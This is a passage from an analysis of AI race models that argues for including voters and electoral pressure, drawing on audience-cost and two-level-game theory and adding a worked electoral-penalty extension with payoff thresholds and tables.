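Voters go to the polls on fixed dates, however fast AI progresses. In most games of Intelligence Rising, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for. There is some evidence of this in the United States, where Anthropic's research accelerated while Congress was still drafting bills. If a race lasts three years, Americans will have one or two national elections to influence it.

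But politicians react to elections in advance, as the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania did on data centres. Leaders also time unpopular decisions around elections. Trager and Vavreck's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* begins with Henry Kissinger advising President Nixon in 1971 to delay the withdrawal from Vietnam, so that any bad results would come too late to affect the 1972 election. A president who thought a pause in AI development would look weak could similarly put it off until after an election.

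Speed is therefore a good reason to give voters less weight, especially near the end of a race, but not to ignore them, because the current race has already lasted through one midterm election and may well last until a presidential one.

### Which way would voters push?

A modeller might also hesitate to include voters because they could push for either more or less caution. If Leicht is right that public attention makes AI policy volatile, a model that assumes voters always want caution could be worse than one without voters.

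Politicians act as if voters want the United States to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing that May at which Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the race and Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Within weeks they took opposite sides on the moratorium, so agreeing about China didn't commit either of them to a position on regulation.

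*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) suggests that voters may give leaders more leeway when they escalate an international dispute with a rival. The paper estimates how much political damage leaders suffer at home for backing down in a dispute. In democracies that have rivals, the damage is on average about as low as in autocracies with legal procedures for removing the leader, such as China. The data concern military disputes, and voters may not react the same way to a race to build AI.

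Most Americans tell pollsters that they want safety rules even if the rules reduce the country's lead over China, but few have had to choose a candidate on that basis. It is uncertain whether voters would push AI developers to slow down or speed up, and they may respond differently to a nearby data centre than to a Chinese breakthrough. A model can allow for this by letting the value for electoral pressure be positive or negative. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* already has sliders for readers' own estimates of the chance of doom, and it could include another for electoral pressure.

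### A field of engineers and strategists?

Critics of the field say voters are left out because technical and security experts build these models and don't think much about elections. The field's membership fits that description quite well. The Roussel paper lists seven authors, six at philosophy institutes and one at an institute for particle physics. The three organisers of Intelligence Rising have doctorates in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems. They recruited new organisers through their professional networks, and all five of their conference games were at meetings of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk.

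But political scientists have been involved too. Abraham and colleagues' centre at RAND says it brings political scientists together with technologists and economists. Robert Trager studied the political costs that presidents face in international crises, then co-wrote models of technology races. Roussel and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both cite those models. The papers that RAND and Perry World House commissioned from specialists in international relations still concentrated on states, companies and nuclear weapons.

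A shortage of political scientists therefore can't be the whole explanation. A shortage of people who study legislatures and elections may be a better one, because a scholar of deterrence and a scholar of congressional primaries can work in the same department and have read few of the same things. But this is only a pattern in who writes the papers. Showing that it explains what they leave out would require comparing models by people with different training, and too few race models include voters to do that.

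### Tools that already exist

Putnam replaced the unitary actor with a two-level game, in which a national leader bargains with foreign leaders and with domestic legislators, parties and interest groups at the same time. Both countries have to ratify the same deal, either through a formal vote or with the cooperation of the people it depends on. A country's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is all the deals its domestic side would accept. An agreement is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

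Tighter limits at home help a negotiator until they make agreement impossible. Suppose American and Chinese negotiators are discussing how long both countries will pause. The Senate would ratify anything up to nine months, and the Chinese leadership won't accept less than six, so they can agree on six to nine months. If an election cuts the Senate's limit to seven, the president can truthfully say that the Senate won't go further, and the Chinese will have to settle for six to seven months. If the election cuts the limit to five, no deal is possible.

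Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a leader breaks a promise out of self-interest, from involuntary defection, in which a leader who meant to comply can't get the deal ratified. The models of rival states deal almost entirely with voluntary defection. For the United States, failure to ratify may be the bigger danger, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but the next president is usually free to abandon it.

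International bargaining can also change which side wins a domestic policy dispute. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and President Carter agreed to let American oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that each policy already had supporters within that country's government, but they couldn't get it adopted until foreign governments asked for it too. Similarly, Americans who can't get an AI slowdown through Congress might get one through an international agreement that also binds China, and companies that refuse to slow down alone would have less reason to object.

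*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers a political penalty at home, called an "audience cost", which grows as the public confrontation continues. Because retreat carries this penalty, a rival can learn something about what a leader is willing to do from the decision to stand firm. Fearon concluded that democracies, whose leaders face stronger domestic audiences, should be able to signal their intentions more credibly. Later researchers have disputed how often audience costs work this way and whether democracies have an advantage.

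The same mechanism could in principle support a promise to hold back on AI. A president who broke a public promise to pause would lose votes, so a rival would have some reason to believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a survey experiment that concluded audience costs can make reassurances credible, but it doubts that they would be enough here. Americans might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. To deter a leader who wanted to dominate other states, the political penalty would also have to outweigh the gains from dominance, which could be enormous. The paper considers escrow more promising. The United States would hand over assets and lose them if it broke its word, so it would have a reason to comply even if voters didn't care.

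### Adding an electoral cost

The extension below is this report's own, not Roussel and colleagues'. It keeps their base case of two equal states, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. C still measures how bad losing control is, relative to the value of winning safely.

The only change is an electoral penalty, e, which the US government, but not its rival, incurs whenever it races. If e is 0.1, the government minds the expected loss at the polls as much as it would mind losing a tenth of the value of a safe victory. Unlike Fearon's audience, these voters dislike the policy itself, whether or not the president promised otherwise.

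Suppose first that the rival pauses. The United States gets 0.5 if it pauses too. If it races, it wins about 82 per cent of the time, and its payoff is:

0.8176 × (0.85 − 0.15C) − e = 0.6949 − 0.1226C − e

Pausing is at least as good when 0.5 is no smaller than this, which means:

C ≥ (0.1949 − e) / 0.1226

With no electoral penalty, the threshold is 1.59. With a penalty of e = 0.1, it falls to about 0.77. The rival's threshold stays at 1.59 because its government faces no such penalty.

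If the rival races, the United States gets 0.1824 − 0.1226C by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C − e by racing. Pausing is at least as good when:

C ≥ (0.2426 − e) / 0.02736

This threshold starts at 8.86 and falls to 5.21 when e = 0.1. (The formulas show rounded numbers, but the thresholds come from exact ones.)

Now let C be 1.2, so that losing control is slightly worse than winning safely is good. The rival races whatever the United States does, because 1.2 is below both of its thresholds. The US government can pause alone, which is worth 0.035, or race, which is worth 0.245 − e, so it pauses only if e exceeds about 0.21.

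| US government's payoff when C = 1.2 | e = 0 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| US races, rival pauses | 0.548 | 0.448 | 0.298 |
| US pauses, rival races | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Both race | 0.245 | 0.145 | −0.005 |

With an electoral penalty of 0.1, both states still race, so an outside observer would see no sign of the voters' influence. But the US government would now keep to a joint pause without outside enforcement, because its payoff would be 0.448 from cheating and 0.5 from complying. An agreement would therefore need inspectors mainly to watch the rival.

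With an electoral cost of 0.25, the United States pauses alone, which may not be good for Americans. The rival then wins about 82 per cent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12 per cent. Excluding the electoral cost, the country's payoff drops from 0.245 to 0.035. Voters would still consider the pause worthwhile if they thought losing control was at least nine times as bad as winning safely was good.

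Voter pressure does more good when both governments take the danger more seriously. In the game that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, where C is 3, an electoral penalty above about 0.16 makes the United States pause whatever its rival does, and the rival then does best to pause too. Voters in one country could therefore end the race for both, even if the other country held no elections.

Voters could make cooperation harder to sustain if the game continues over many rounds. In Abraham and colleagues' model of such a game, cooperation depends on each country's threat to accelerate if the other cheats. A rival might not believe that threat if American voters would punish their government for carrying it out.

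Nobody has measured e, and 0.1 is only an illustration. The electoral penalty for racing seems to have been small in the 2026 elections, since few people seem to have chosen a candidate because of AI. It is probably smaller still for a president who can't run again, since it would affect him only through his party. A government should also discount the penalty if the race may end before the election. If it expects a penalty of 0.3 but sees only a one-in-three chance that the election will come before the race ends, e is 0.1.

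### When voters punish falling behind

If voters reward a government for racing, e becomes negative and both American thresholds rise.

| Electoral cost of racing | US pauses if the rival pauses when C is at least | US pauses even if the rival races when C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 (always) | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 5.21 |
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| −0.1 | 2.40 | 12.52 |

Even a small reward for racing can do harm. If C is 2 and voters have no influence, a joint pause is stable. But a reward for racing of just over 0.05, about a twentieth of the value of a safe victory, gives the United States a reason to break the pause. The rival would then race too, and the race would be the only stable outcome.

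Voters might punish a government whose country loses, rather than reward racing itself. Racing lowers the chance of losing by about 32 percentage points, whether the rival pauses or races, so a penalty for losing has about a third of the effect of an equally large reward for racing. In this example, the penalty would have to be roughly 0.16 to break the joint pause.

The same voters could dislike the race while it continues and punish whoever loses it. If a government expected a penalty of 0.1 for racing and 0.3 for losing, the two would almost cancel out, leaving a net electoral penalty of less than 0.01. A model without voters would then give nearly the right answer, even though voters cared about both.

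### What the example leaves out

Companies aren't separate players in this extension, although in reality they decide how fast to work. A government that wanted a pause might fail to make them stop, particularly if they could do the work abroad.

The example also offers only two choices, although a government could require more safety without stopping development. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding such an option but expect it to make sense only in a narrow range of conditions. Suppose an American law made racing 95 per cent safe, the rival stayed at 85 per cent, and the extra care slowed American developers in proportion, as the model's assumptions imply. The United States would then win about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent if it paused alone. The risk of catastrophe would be about 12 per cent in both cases.

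When C is 1.2, a law setting a minimum level of safety is worth 0.108 to the United States. If the law satisfied voters, so that the government faced the electoral penalty e only for racing without it, the government would prefer the law once e exceeded about 0.14. It would prefer a pause only once e exceeded 0.21. This fits the polls, in which mandatory standards are more popular than a ban. None of the state laws passed so far sets a minimum level of safety.

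Finally, the game is played only once, so it leaves out institutions that outlast an election. President Biden's executive order on AI was revoked after the change of president, despite any electoral pressure behind it. A statute is harder to undo, because repealing it normally takes both chambers of Congress and the president. If voters cared about AI for only one election and Congress passed a law in that time, the law could keep restraining developers after voters lost interest.
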